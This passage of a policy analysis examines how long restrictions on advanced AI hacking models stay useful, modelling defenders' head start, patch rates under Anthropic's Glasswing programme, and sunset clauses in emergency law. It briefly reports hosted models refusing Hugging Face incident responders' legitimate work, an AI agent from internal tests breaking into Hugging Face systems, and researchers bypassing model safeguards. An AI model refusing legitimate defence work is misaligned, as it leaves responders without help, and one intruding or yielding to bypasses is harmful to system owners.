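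People forecast quantities that change smoothly much better. In February 2026 Epoch AI predicted that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter, which was within 1% of the $156.1 billion that Mantell and Stewart report they spent. But the quarter was already under way when Epoch made the forecast, and a total across several companies hides the surprises at each one. The date an open-weight match arrives is much less predictable because it depends on one company's success with one model.

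Because forecasts tend to be too slow, a restriction based on one would usually outlast its usefulness. An official who is about to limit a closed model already knows when it reached its level of capability, and only has to forecast when an open-weight model will match it. The usual error would be to expect this too late. Some forecasts err the other way. In the discussion under *How far behind are open models?*, one contributor had expected DeepSeek V4 to shorten the gap more than it did in the early results.

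### A range of months, but not a date

The lag can be forecast roughly, because the time open models take to match an important closed model has not varied much. It was 8.5 months for o1-preview, 4.8 for Claude Opus 4.5, 6 for GPT-5.2, 4.9 for Mythos 5 and probably 6.9 for Mythos Preview. A guess of six months each time would have been off by 1.1 months on average and 2.5 at most. These errors somewhat understate the uncertainty, since the six-month guess comes from the same cases and the list leaves out any closed model that open ones have not yet matched. The same open release also matched both Mythos models. Still, a range of roughly four to nine months seems reasonable for a new restricted model, as long as several developers can still afford to train strong models and are willing to publish them.

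A date is harder to forecast, because even developers can't reliably predict their own releases. Z.ai missed its planned release month for GLM-5.5, and the new estimate of early 2027 or later depends on a rule that Z.ai does not control. An outside official would know less than Z.ai did, and would also need to guess which company will catch up first and whether it will publish the weights.

The lag is hardest to forecast after a sudden jump in capability. In July, UK AISI warned that its measured lag was "not predictive" of whether open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and later that month Kimi K3 did badly in joint hacking tests by AISI and CAISI. A reasonable forecast at that point would have added Mythos Preview's estimated seven-month lead over the trend to the usual lag of four to seven months, giving a total of 11 to 14 months and a match between March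 and June 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived in November 2026, four months before the start of that range.

The people who ignored the jump therefore made the better forecast, but one case doesn't establish a rule. How long a jump lasts probably depends on its cause. Rivals can copy a new training method once they work out what it is, but an advance that comes mainly from a huge amount of computing would take longer to match, especially under the new chip rule. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of advance it is when an official has to decide on a restriction.

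## How much security does the delay buy?

In 2026 a few months' delay let some well-staffed software companies repair hundreds of flaws each. But by November, when open-weight models were catching up, volunteer projects had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The value of a restriction depends on how fast defenders work, how soon attackers get the capability another way, and how many of the people it shuts out are defenders.

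### Whom a restriction delays

Commey's model assumes that each group shut out of a restricted AI finds an adequate substitute at a random time. The chance of finding one in the next week stays the same however long the search has lasted. For illustration, Commey uses invented rates of λ_S = 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and λ_D = 0.70 a year for ordinary defenders. The average wait is 1/λ, or about 1.05 years for attackers and 1.43 years for defenders.

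The probability that a group has a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). After one year, this probability is 61% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, giving everyone access at that point would add more capability to the defenders, because they are less likely to have a substitute already.

Commey also adds up access over time, using a discount rate ρ that makes early access count for more. A group's discounted access under a restriction is

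A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

With Commey's ρ of 0.35, immediate access is worth 1/ρ, or 2.86 discounted years. The restriction leaves attackers with 2.09 of those years and defenders with 1.90, so defenders lose more. At any discount rate, the group that finds substitutes faster gets more access under a restriction.

A restriction can still be worthwhile even if attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. Suppose λ is 2 for attackers and 0.5 for defenders, and the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. After a year, open access would add 0.68 units of capability to the attackers and 0.61 to the defenders. Casual misuse also favours restriction, because people who would never look for a substitute have a λ near zero. Irreversibility does too, but it is mainly an argument against publishing weights.

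Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window followed by release in 31.3%, lasting controlled access in 18.3%, and releasing weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases when Commey used narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It was best in only 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse, but 38.2% in the highest. The case for a lasting restriction therefore seems to depend more on casual wrongdoers than on spies or organised criminals.

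None of the four policies quite matches reopening a hosted model, which should allow less misuse than publishing the weights.

One incident shows how restrictions can delay defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into some of the computer systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The company's responders had more than 17,000 recorded attacker events to analyse, but the hosted commercial models they tried refused material containing real attack commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2 running on their own machines. Commey notes that nobody measured how much time the responders lost to the refusals. The attacking agent came from OpenAI's internal tests, so limits on customers would not have stopped it.

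### The chance that a head start works

Defenders with early access also need time to turn it into protection. In Commey's model they finish at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the window lasts for a time τ. The probability density of defenders finishing at time t while attackers still have nothing is μe^(−μt) × e^(−λt). Integrating from 0 to τ gives the chance that the head start works:

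P = [μ/(μ + λ)] · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Suppose defenders take six months on average, so μ = 2 a year, and the window also lasts six months. With Commey's attacker rate of λ = 0.95 a year, defenders have a 52% chance of being ready before attackers and before the window closes. If attackers average five months, which is about the lag from Mythos 5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro, λ is 2.4 and the chance drops to 40%. Attackers are then ready first in 49% of cases, and in the other 11% the window closes before either side is ready.

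| Defenders and window | Attackers average 12.6 months (λ = 0.95) | Attackers average 5 months (λ = 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average 6 months, half-year window | 52% | 40% |
| Average 6 months, one-year window | 64% | 45% |
| Average 3 months, half-year window | 74% | 60% |

When attackers are fast, doubling the window raises the chance by about 5 percentage points, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it by about 20. Even with an endless window, the chance would be only 45%. An official who wants more security from a restriction should therefore speed up repairs before extending the deadline.

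A constant rate doesn't fit open-weight releases well. At λ = 2.4, it gives attackers an 18% chance of getting a substitute in the first month, but open-weight models usually took at least four months to match an important closed model. If the match always came after exactly five months, defenders with μ = 2 would finish first 57% of the time. A constant rate suits theft better, because a thief could succeed in any week.

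The formula also describes a single repair. Over many independent repairs, defenders can expect to complete 40% in time. If the selected defenders maintain only half the software at risk, 20% of the total is protected in time.

### What Glasswing's partners found and fixed

The first Glasswing partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic reported that by late May 2026, most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. The network company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, including 400 serious ones.

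In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that 180 of these were high-severity. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, according to Willison, and 423 from all sources in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits AI with much better coverage of flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, which older automated tests rarely found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

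Mozilla is close to a best case, since it has a security team, controls its own code and can update its users automatically. Even so, a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to OpenAI (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, November 2026). GPT-6 Cyber may be better at finding flaws than Mythos Preview, so attackers with a Mythos-level model might have missed these too. But defenders can't assume that one period of early access is enough to find everything.

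Volunteer projects repaired far less. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of them (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

These totals imply that μ is at most roughly 1.1 a year, because even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of those flaws would still have been unpatched 164 days later. In Commey's formula with a half-year window, that rate lowers the chance of success from 52% to 34% with slow attackers, and from 40% to 26% with fast ones.

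The true patch rate for serious flaws could be higher. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and 1,129 of the May reports had not gone through its normal checks, so some may have been false alarms. Anthropic also wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That sounds much faster than the patch rate because the average covers only the 75 of 530 serious flaws that maintainers had patched by then, which leaves out the slower repairs.

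The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher about the results. It counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and calls the record damning. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had counted 202 two months earlier. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, argues that part of VulnCheck's criticism depends on a reading that Anthropic's figures do not support. Cornelißen also points out that outsiders can see only the open-source work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without telling anyone. The public record therefore probably makes the programme look less useful than it was.

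VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. The patches may have come in time, or the flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, so we can't tell from the count whether the head start prevented attacks.

### The queue behind the model

More time with a restricted model mainly produces more reports of possible flaws, which people were already struggling to handle. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI makes it easy to suspect a flaw, so the limit becomes the number of people who can check reports and review and release patches. Anthropic reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that in six months it had found over 29,000 possible flaws and had people check about 6,000. By 2 November the total found was 37,966. About 28,000 of these had neither been through an outside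 check nor gone straight to maintainers. At 1,000 a month, checking them would take more than two years.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic's new scanning service lets projects sign up for regular scans, but VulnCheck objects that it also leaves maintainers to check the findings. The curl project's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

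Companies that repair their own code avoid much of this queue. Customers of a new Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that is generally available. These flaws may have been easier to fix than those in open-source projects, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, many defenders can apparently repair a lot with a weaker model while a selected few use the best one.

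Governments can help with the checking too. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that verifies AI-assisted findings, ranks them and sends them to the right defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gives no figures for how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.

### How long a patch takes to reach users

A patch protects people only after they install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the median time from public fix to release was 19 days for 18 Firefox flaws. Microsoft's automatic service for businesses typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's devices, and does not force a restart until day 11.

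Many organisations take much longer. In Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, the median time to fully fix a known exploited flaw was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CPO Magazine. The same report found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of such flaws, down from 38%, according to Eclypsium, a security company. The data end in October 2025, so they don't include the extra patches from Glasswing. Patching takes time because staff often have to test a patch to avoid crashing their systems, and many patches require them to take a system offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

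Two weeks to write a patch, 19 days to release it and 43 days to install it add up to 76 days, or a μ of about 4.8 a year. With a half-year window and λ = 2.4, the head start would work 65% of the time. This estimate is optimistic. It combines averages from different kinds of software and leaves out flaws that nobody fixes.

Patching also creates a new risk, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. In a 2020 analysis that Xiao and colleagues cite, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. Mythos Preview produced eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes in about 12 hours, and eight from 21 Windows fixes for about $2,000 each. Real attackers are also getting faster. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in the AI development tool Langflow 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a program called Marimo less than ten hours after.

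An open-weight model can now also turn public security fixes into working exploits. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Similar attempts on Chrome failed, despite about $100,000 of computing.

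Firefox was vulnerable even though Mozilla was one of the most successful users of Mythos Preview. Finding old flaws during a head start doesn't protect users from attacks based on new fixes, so defenders also need to use that time to speed up their updates. Mozilla and Google have moved to weekly browser updates. Ament and colleagues warn that a week may still be too long and suggest keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

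The test also shows that replication can come too late as a sign of danger, since GLM-5.3 had still not matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but the Firefox results support their concern. For this kind of attack, the useful head start lasted less than five months, until GLM-5.3 came out in August.

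*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and used the time to evaluate the model with vetted security partners. With μ = 2 and λ = 2.4, a two-week window works about 7% of the time. That long a delay may be enough to fix the model's safeguards or warn a few companies, but not to repair much software.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

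Attacks using AI increased soon after GLM-5.3 came out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to hosted ones. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. AI is suspected in many of these cases.

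The timing of the increase fits GLM-5.3, but neither report attributes it to a particular model. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Restricting the best hacking models would probably not have stopped attacks like these. Basic precautions, such as installing updates and requiring a second proof of identity at login, protect organisations whatever model an attacker uses.

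### The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in December 2026

Sometimes defenders don't need the restricted model. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding the methods and the names of the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

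The case for secrecy is stronger here than it was for Glasswing. Software makers needed access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in their code, so restricting it kept many of them from doing so. But organisations can switch to the newer cryptographic standards without knowing the attack or using the model that found it. Withholding the method therefore delays attackers while hindering most defenders very little.

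The available time may still be too short. Both companies moved their switch forward to the first half of 2027. If open-weight models take four to nine months from the announcement to match the capability, one that can rediscover the weaknesses will arrive between April and September 2027. Organisations with fewer engineers could easily take longer to switch. The lag also began before the announcement, because the unreleased models already had the capability. Two companies found such weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could too, and rivals now know from the announcement that there is something to find.

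Suppose that, on average, organisations take a year to switch and attackers take six months to learn the method. With no planned publication date, an organisation's chance of switching in time is μ/(μ + λ) = 1/(1 + 2), or one in three. Keeping the method secret for longer can't improve those odds once someone else has found it. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching later won't protect messages attackers have already recorded. An estimate of the lag would therefore be most useful here for setting a deadline for switching, and would be a poor reason to publish the method.

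### Ways around a restriction before replication

Attackers can also gain access through theft, resold access or bypassed safeguards, without waiting for an open-weight model. In Commey's model, the rates of independent routes are added together. If open-weight replication takes five months on average and the other routes together succeed once a year on average, λ rises from 2.4 to 3.4. With μ = 2 and a half-year window, the chance of a successful head start falls from 40% to 35%.

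That one-a-year figure is a guess. According to Commey, nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers need to get a substitute by any route. Routes other than open-weight models matter most in the first few months, when an open-weight match is unlikely. They also serve different people. A spy agency might steal weights and keep them secret, while a reseller would offer access to anyone who paid.

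Developers can make each route harder. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also moved sensitive models to restricted computing clusters. The article doesn't say how serious the issues were or whether any could have exposed model weights, so the number fixed is little help in judging the risk of theft.

Safeguards on hosted models also vary in strength. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's safeguarded models, but the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5 in June shows that a more determined tester can find a gap. A bypass may unlock only part of a model's hacking ability, whereas stolen weights give the thief all of it permanently.

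### What attackers still lack after replication

Publishing weights doesn't give everyone the means to use them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips). Few casual wrongdoers have that much hardware, and most small hospitals and volunteer projects don't have it either.

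However, users of an open-weight model can rent time on somebody else's machines. Ament and colleagues used paid services to run GLM-5.3, and their requests were never refused and never triggered a safeguard. They presented the work as a security exercise, but say it otherwise looked just like a real attack. A provider that hosts an open-weight model could check its customers as carefully as Anthropic does, but an attacker can choose a provider that doesn't.

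The $1,000 cost per Firefox attack also leaves out some of the work. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total, which included preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. Xiao and colleagues add that real attackers still have to find targets, deliver the attack and avoid detection. These obstacles give defenders some protection after replication, but restricting the hosted model doesn't increase them for someone already using an open-weight one.

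Hardware requirements also fall with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. For several months after replication, a restriction could therefore keep a capability from someone with only a home computer, but it would do little to stop an attacker who can rent machines.

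## Do sunset clauses end emergency measures?

Sunset clauses rarely end emergency measures that one official can renew alone. They work better when the legislature must vote on renewal, though lawmakers often renew a power several times before letting it lapse. Even after a power lapses, a government can sometimes keep using it under old court orders or rely on another law.

| Measure | Length of term | Who must act to renew it | Result |
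|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergencies | 1 year | President | Many renewed for decades |
| US surveillance under section 702 | Weeks to about 6 years | Congress and president | Renewed repeatedly, lapsed in June 2026 |
| US Patriot Act surveillance powers | Weeks to about 4½ years | Congress and president | Most made permanent, the rest lapsed in March 2020 |
| US assault weapons ban | 10 years | Congress and president | Expired in 2004 |
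| UK Coronavirus Act | 2 years, with a vote every 6 months | Parliament, or ministers for short extensions | Most remaining temporary powers expired in March 2022 |
| French state of emergency | 12 days, then months at a time | Parliament | Ended in 2017 after two years |

### What an expiry date changes

A sunset clause makes a law expire if lawmakers do nothing. They can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one, so formally the two differ only in this default. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that the default matters a great deal because it is so hard to get anything through a legislature.

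In a simple model, keeping a measure is worth B to the people who control it, while renewing it burdens them by c and repealing it burdens them by r. They repeal a permanent measure only if B < −r, meaning that keeping it harms them more than repealing it would. They let a temporary measure expire if B < c. The expiry date makes a difference only when B is between −r and c. In a legislature, c is large because a renewal takes time, votes and concessions. For an official who can renew with a signature, c is close to zero. If that official also fears being blamed for the next attack, B is positive and the measure continues.

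Supporters also expect a deadline to force a review. Alexander Hamilton made this case in the Federalist Papers when he defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He argued that Congress would have to debate the need for an army at least every two years, and that the opposition could use the debate to warn the public. Congress has kept funding an army ever since, so the limit has forced regular votes but hasn't ended the funding.

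Gersen favours temporary laws as the normal response to new risks, mainly because lawmakers who decide in stages know more at the second stage. This helps most when their first decision was probably wrong. People also tend to overestimate a newly recognised danger, and a temporary law gives the alarm time to fade before anyone makes a lasting commitment. The argument fits AI restrictions well, since officials can only guess at first when an open-weight model will catch up, but can later test whether one has.

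Gersen admits two weaknesses. Lawmakers may examine a measure less carefully because it is temporary, in which case better information won't help much. And if the first decision was right, the deadline makes them repeat the work and gives opponents another chance to defeat the measure.

The legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), compares sunset clauses with experimental laws, which apply a rule to a limited group for a limited time so that lawmakers can evaluate the results. A defender-first window could serve as such an experiment if someone compared how many flaws the selected defenders fixed with how many other defenders fixed. Antonios Kouroutakis, also a legal scholar, focuses more on the balance of power in *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017), arguing that a government that needs parliament's consent to keep an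 exceptional power remains answerable to parliament. In their joint article *Snoozing Democracy* (2016), they warn that legislators can keep putting off the decision.

An expiry date also makes a measure easier to pass, because doubters can accept it temporarily. This helps a government respond quickly, but it may also lead the government to adopt more restrictions.

### Emergencies that a president renews alone

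An expiry date can fail to end an emergency measure when renewal takes little effort, as under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976. An emergency declared by a president ends after a year by default, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. To continue it, the president only has to publish a notice and send it to Congress. Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* reproduces the September 2024 notice for the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its stated reason is that "the terrorist threat continues". Zhang (2026), in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, reports the latest renewal.

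The oldest U.S. national emergency still in force dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, according to Little (2025). The number in force has also grown. Aftergood (2019), in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS*, cites a February 2019 count of 30 emergencies in force and 21 that had ended. Little puts the number in force at around 40 in January 2025.

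The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records how each emergency ended. Of the first 33, declared between November 1979 and September 2001, nine were still in force in June 2026 and presidents had revoked 22. Only one, which protected property connected with Russian uranium, clearly expired under the one-year rule. When it expired in 2013, President Obama had already declared a new emergency that protected the same property. No president seems to have either ended or renewed the remaining one, a 1980 declaration about Iran.

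The yearly deadline may have prompted a few of the revocations. Five came within two days of an emergency's anniversary, but in two cases the order that ended the emergency also declared a new one. Another emergency, over Iranian oil, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the previous renewal had come too early, but the White House renewed it anyway.

An emergency that has been renewed for years may still be justified. All but two of the 33 emergencies used the law behind most American economic sanctions, and Congress may be content for many of those sanctions to continue. But the notices do little to show which ones are still needed.

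Congress has a weak check on these renewals. The Act requires each house to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but for decades Congress largely ignored this duty. In 2019 it voted twice to end an emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) describes a day in November 2026 when the House met for two minutes, the Senate met for 29 seconds, and the official record included four emergency renewals.

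### Surveillance powers that needed a vote

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After a short extension, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. The sunset clause delayed the permanent adoption of those 14 by about four years but didn't prevent it.

Congress kept renewing the other two, together with a related power from 2004, until all three lapsed on 15 March 2020 because the two chambers could not agree on changes. The Senate took up a renewal bill that May (Brookings, *A key intelligence law expires in April*), but Trump threatened a veto and the bill never became law. Agencies could still use the old powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

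Congress has also repeatedly extended Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress enacted it in 2008 with an expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). CyberScoop calls the repeated extensions a "perennial ritual".

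The deadlines did give lawmakers regular chances to change the power, but a renewal can expand an emergency power as well as restrain it. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats credit the 2024 renewal with more than 50 reforms. Goitein (2026) objected in testimony to Congress that the same law greatly widened the range of companies the government could compel to help.

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) reported that its searches of the collected data for Americans' messages fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that the 2024 renewal wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. Pressure from the approaching deadline may have encouraged the decline, but the FBI had already written those procedures. Goitein warns that the FBI does not track all its searches, so the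 true number may be much higher.

### What happened at the 2026 deadline

The next deadline came in April 2026. Trump wanted an 18-month extension without changes, but Republican defections blocked both that and a five-year version, according to Michigan Public (2026). The House then passed a three-year renewal tied to a ban on a central bank digital currency, which had no chance in the Senate. Congress instead passed a temporary extension, its second that month, by 261 votes to 111 in the House. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 12 June.

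Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House failed to pass another short extension on 11 June. Section 702 lapsed the next day for the first time. It isn't clear that Congress had decided the power was no longer needed. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) describes how an uproar over Bill Pulte, Trump's choice for acting head of the intelligence agencies, threatened the vote.

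The surveillance continued after the lapse because a special court had approved a year of collection in March, and the law lets existing court orders run until they expire. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027, 278 days after the lapse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. A similar transition rule could keep an AI restriction in force longer than the entire open-weight lag.

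Before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs had also asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill any gap in surveillance. Presidents have previously used other powers to get around an expired law. Six of the first 33 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list kept export-control regulations in force because the statute authorizing those regulations had lapsed.

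The April deadline also led to a promise of new evidence. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) describes a letter from two leading senators asking the administration to declassify the court's March opinion within 15 days, so that the Senate could read it before debating a longer renewal. The opinion was still unpublished in early December. The deadline prompted senators to ask for the evidence, but the law allowed renewal without it.

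In November the administration asked Congress to restore section 702. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress, which would probably reform section 702, takes office. Civil liberties groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate. Lawmakers may never decide separately on an emergency power that is inside a huge bill they have to pass.

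### Britain, France and the American states

The UK Coronavirus Act became law on 25 March 2020, with a two-year limit on most of its temporary powers and a vote in the House of Commons every six months. Members voted to continue the powers by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. They could vote only on the temporary powers as a whole, so a member who objected to one power had to choose between keeping it and ending them all. Ministers dropped some powers early. Most of the rest expired on schedule in March 2022, but ministers extended a few for six months.

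This is a real case of expiry, but the pandemic had eased and the government no longer needed most of the powers. Ministers also made most of the lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law rather than the Act, and that law had no expiry date.

France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Its original term was 12 days, but renewals kept it in force for two years, according to Temple University. When it ended in 2017, some of its restrictions continued because a new anti-terrorism law moved versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law.

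American states tried sunset clauses on a larger scale. The first such state law dates from 1976, and about half the states adopted one, according to Gersen. The laws ended government agencies on set dates unless the legislature renewed them after a review. Gersen cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who found the results disappointing and said the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations that would probably have gone anyway. Preparing for the reviews was also expensive. But Texas has abolished dozens of agencies since 1977, though it often moved their work elsewhere, and a study of Tennessee found that sunset clauses increased legislators' scrutiny of agencies. So a deadline can produce a serious review even when legislators abolish very little.

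### Features that went with real expiry

The most important difference between these cases was who had to agree to a renewal. The yearly notices took presidents almost no effort, and the one-year limit almost never ended an emergency on its own. Renewing the surveillance laws required the agreement of both chambers of Congress, and two sets of powers eventually lapsed because no version could pass. The early British acts suspending habeas corpus, which typically lasted only months, also needed a new vote for each renewal.

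Short terms seem to help mainly when renewal requires a vote. A national emergency has a one-year term but may last for decades, while the assault weapons ban expired after its ten-year term despite proposals to make it permanent. Nearly all the early American riot acts that Gersen mentions had terms of one to three years and then expired. A short term makes the legislature decide more often, but legislators can also use repeated stopgaps to avoid settling the question.

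Changes in political control also affect whether emergency measures end. The Sedition Act of 1798, which punished criticism of the government, expired on 3 March 1801, the day before its opponent Thomas Jefferson became president. An expiry date lets new leaders end a measure by doing nothing, whereas repeal requires a majority in both chambers.

The evidence for published reviews is weaker. No measure in these cases clearly ended because a review had found it unnecessary. That may be because governments published little and didn't tie renewal to any particular finding. An AI restriction could be different, since an open-weight model's performance on stated tests is easier to check than whether a terrorist threat continues. These few well-known cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how much each feature contributes.

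Reformers have proposed making American emergencies harder to renew. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) describes law professor Ilya Somin's plan for short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by judges.

### Larger majorities for each renewal

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The president could act alone for a week or two. The legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months by simple majority, for another two months with 60% of the vote, and for two more with 70%. Every later two-month renewal would need 80%. In the model above, c rises with each renewal, so the measure has to be more clearly worthwhile to survive.

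The 80% requirement would begin a little over six months after the start, around when an open-weight model might be expected to match the restricted one. By then a government would need the support of most of the opposition, which would give it a reason to share evidence and avoid using the power against its opponents.

The 261–111 vote on section 702 was 70.2% of the votes cast but only 60% of all 435 seats, so whether it met the 70% test in Ackerman's rule would depend on which total the law used. Both British votes on the Coronavirus Act exceeded 80% of votes cast, so the rule would have allowed those renewals. It stops measures that divide the parties, not measures that both sides support. If both parties fear the same threat, they can renew a useless restriction as easily as a useful one.

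If renewal requires an 80% vote, just over a fifth of legislators could also end a measure that was still needed, or demand something unrelated for their votes. The dispute over Pulte suggests that legislators may make such demands even under simple majority rule. A government that expects to lose the 80% vote has a strong reason to move the power into permanent law first, as France did even without such a rule.

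### Lobbying and uncertainty

The main argument against sunset clauses is that each deadline starts another round of lobbying. Since the late 1970s, Congress has periodically renewed a group of temporary tax breaks known as "extenders". One of them, a tax credit for research, began in 1981, and Congress renewed it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies had to keep asking for it, and politicians had repeated chances to seek their support. Kysar (2011) also disputes the claim that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

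Gersen's arithmetic shows why more rounds need not mean more lobbying overall. If a rule is worth v a month to a company, and each later month counts for δ times the month before, a permanent rule is worth v/(1 − δ). A rule lasting n months is worth

v(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.99, a permanent rule is worth 100v and a six-month rule about 5.9v. A company would pay much less for the six-month rule, but it might have to pay again at every renewal. If it paid the full value each time, its payments would still add up to 100v in today's terms. The total rises if politicians can also charge for the threat of expiry or if each campaign has fixed costs.

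Repeated lobbying can also make companies more honest. A developer that exaggerates how strong its safeguards are will need to persuade the same officials again in a few months, and they can punish it if they have discovered the exaggeration. Gersen expects this benefit to be greatest where officials and companies would otherwise deal with each other only once.

A deadline can also leave people unsure of their legal duties. Before section 702 lapsed, some lawmakers worried that communications companies would challenge government orders in court and stop handing over data in the meantime (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail. In 2008, after an earlier temporary law expired, the surveillance court ruled that it could still enforce existing orders. Clear transition rules can therefore reduce the uncertainty,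 though they also weaken the expiry date.

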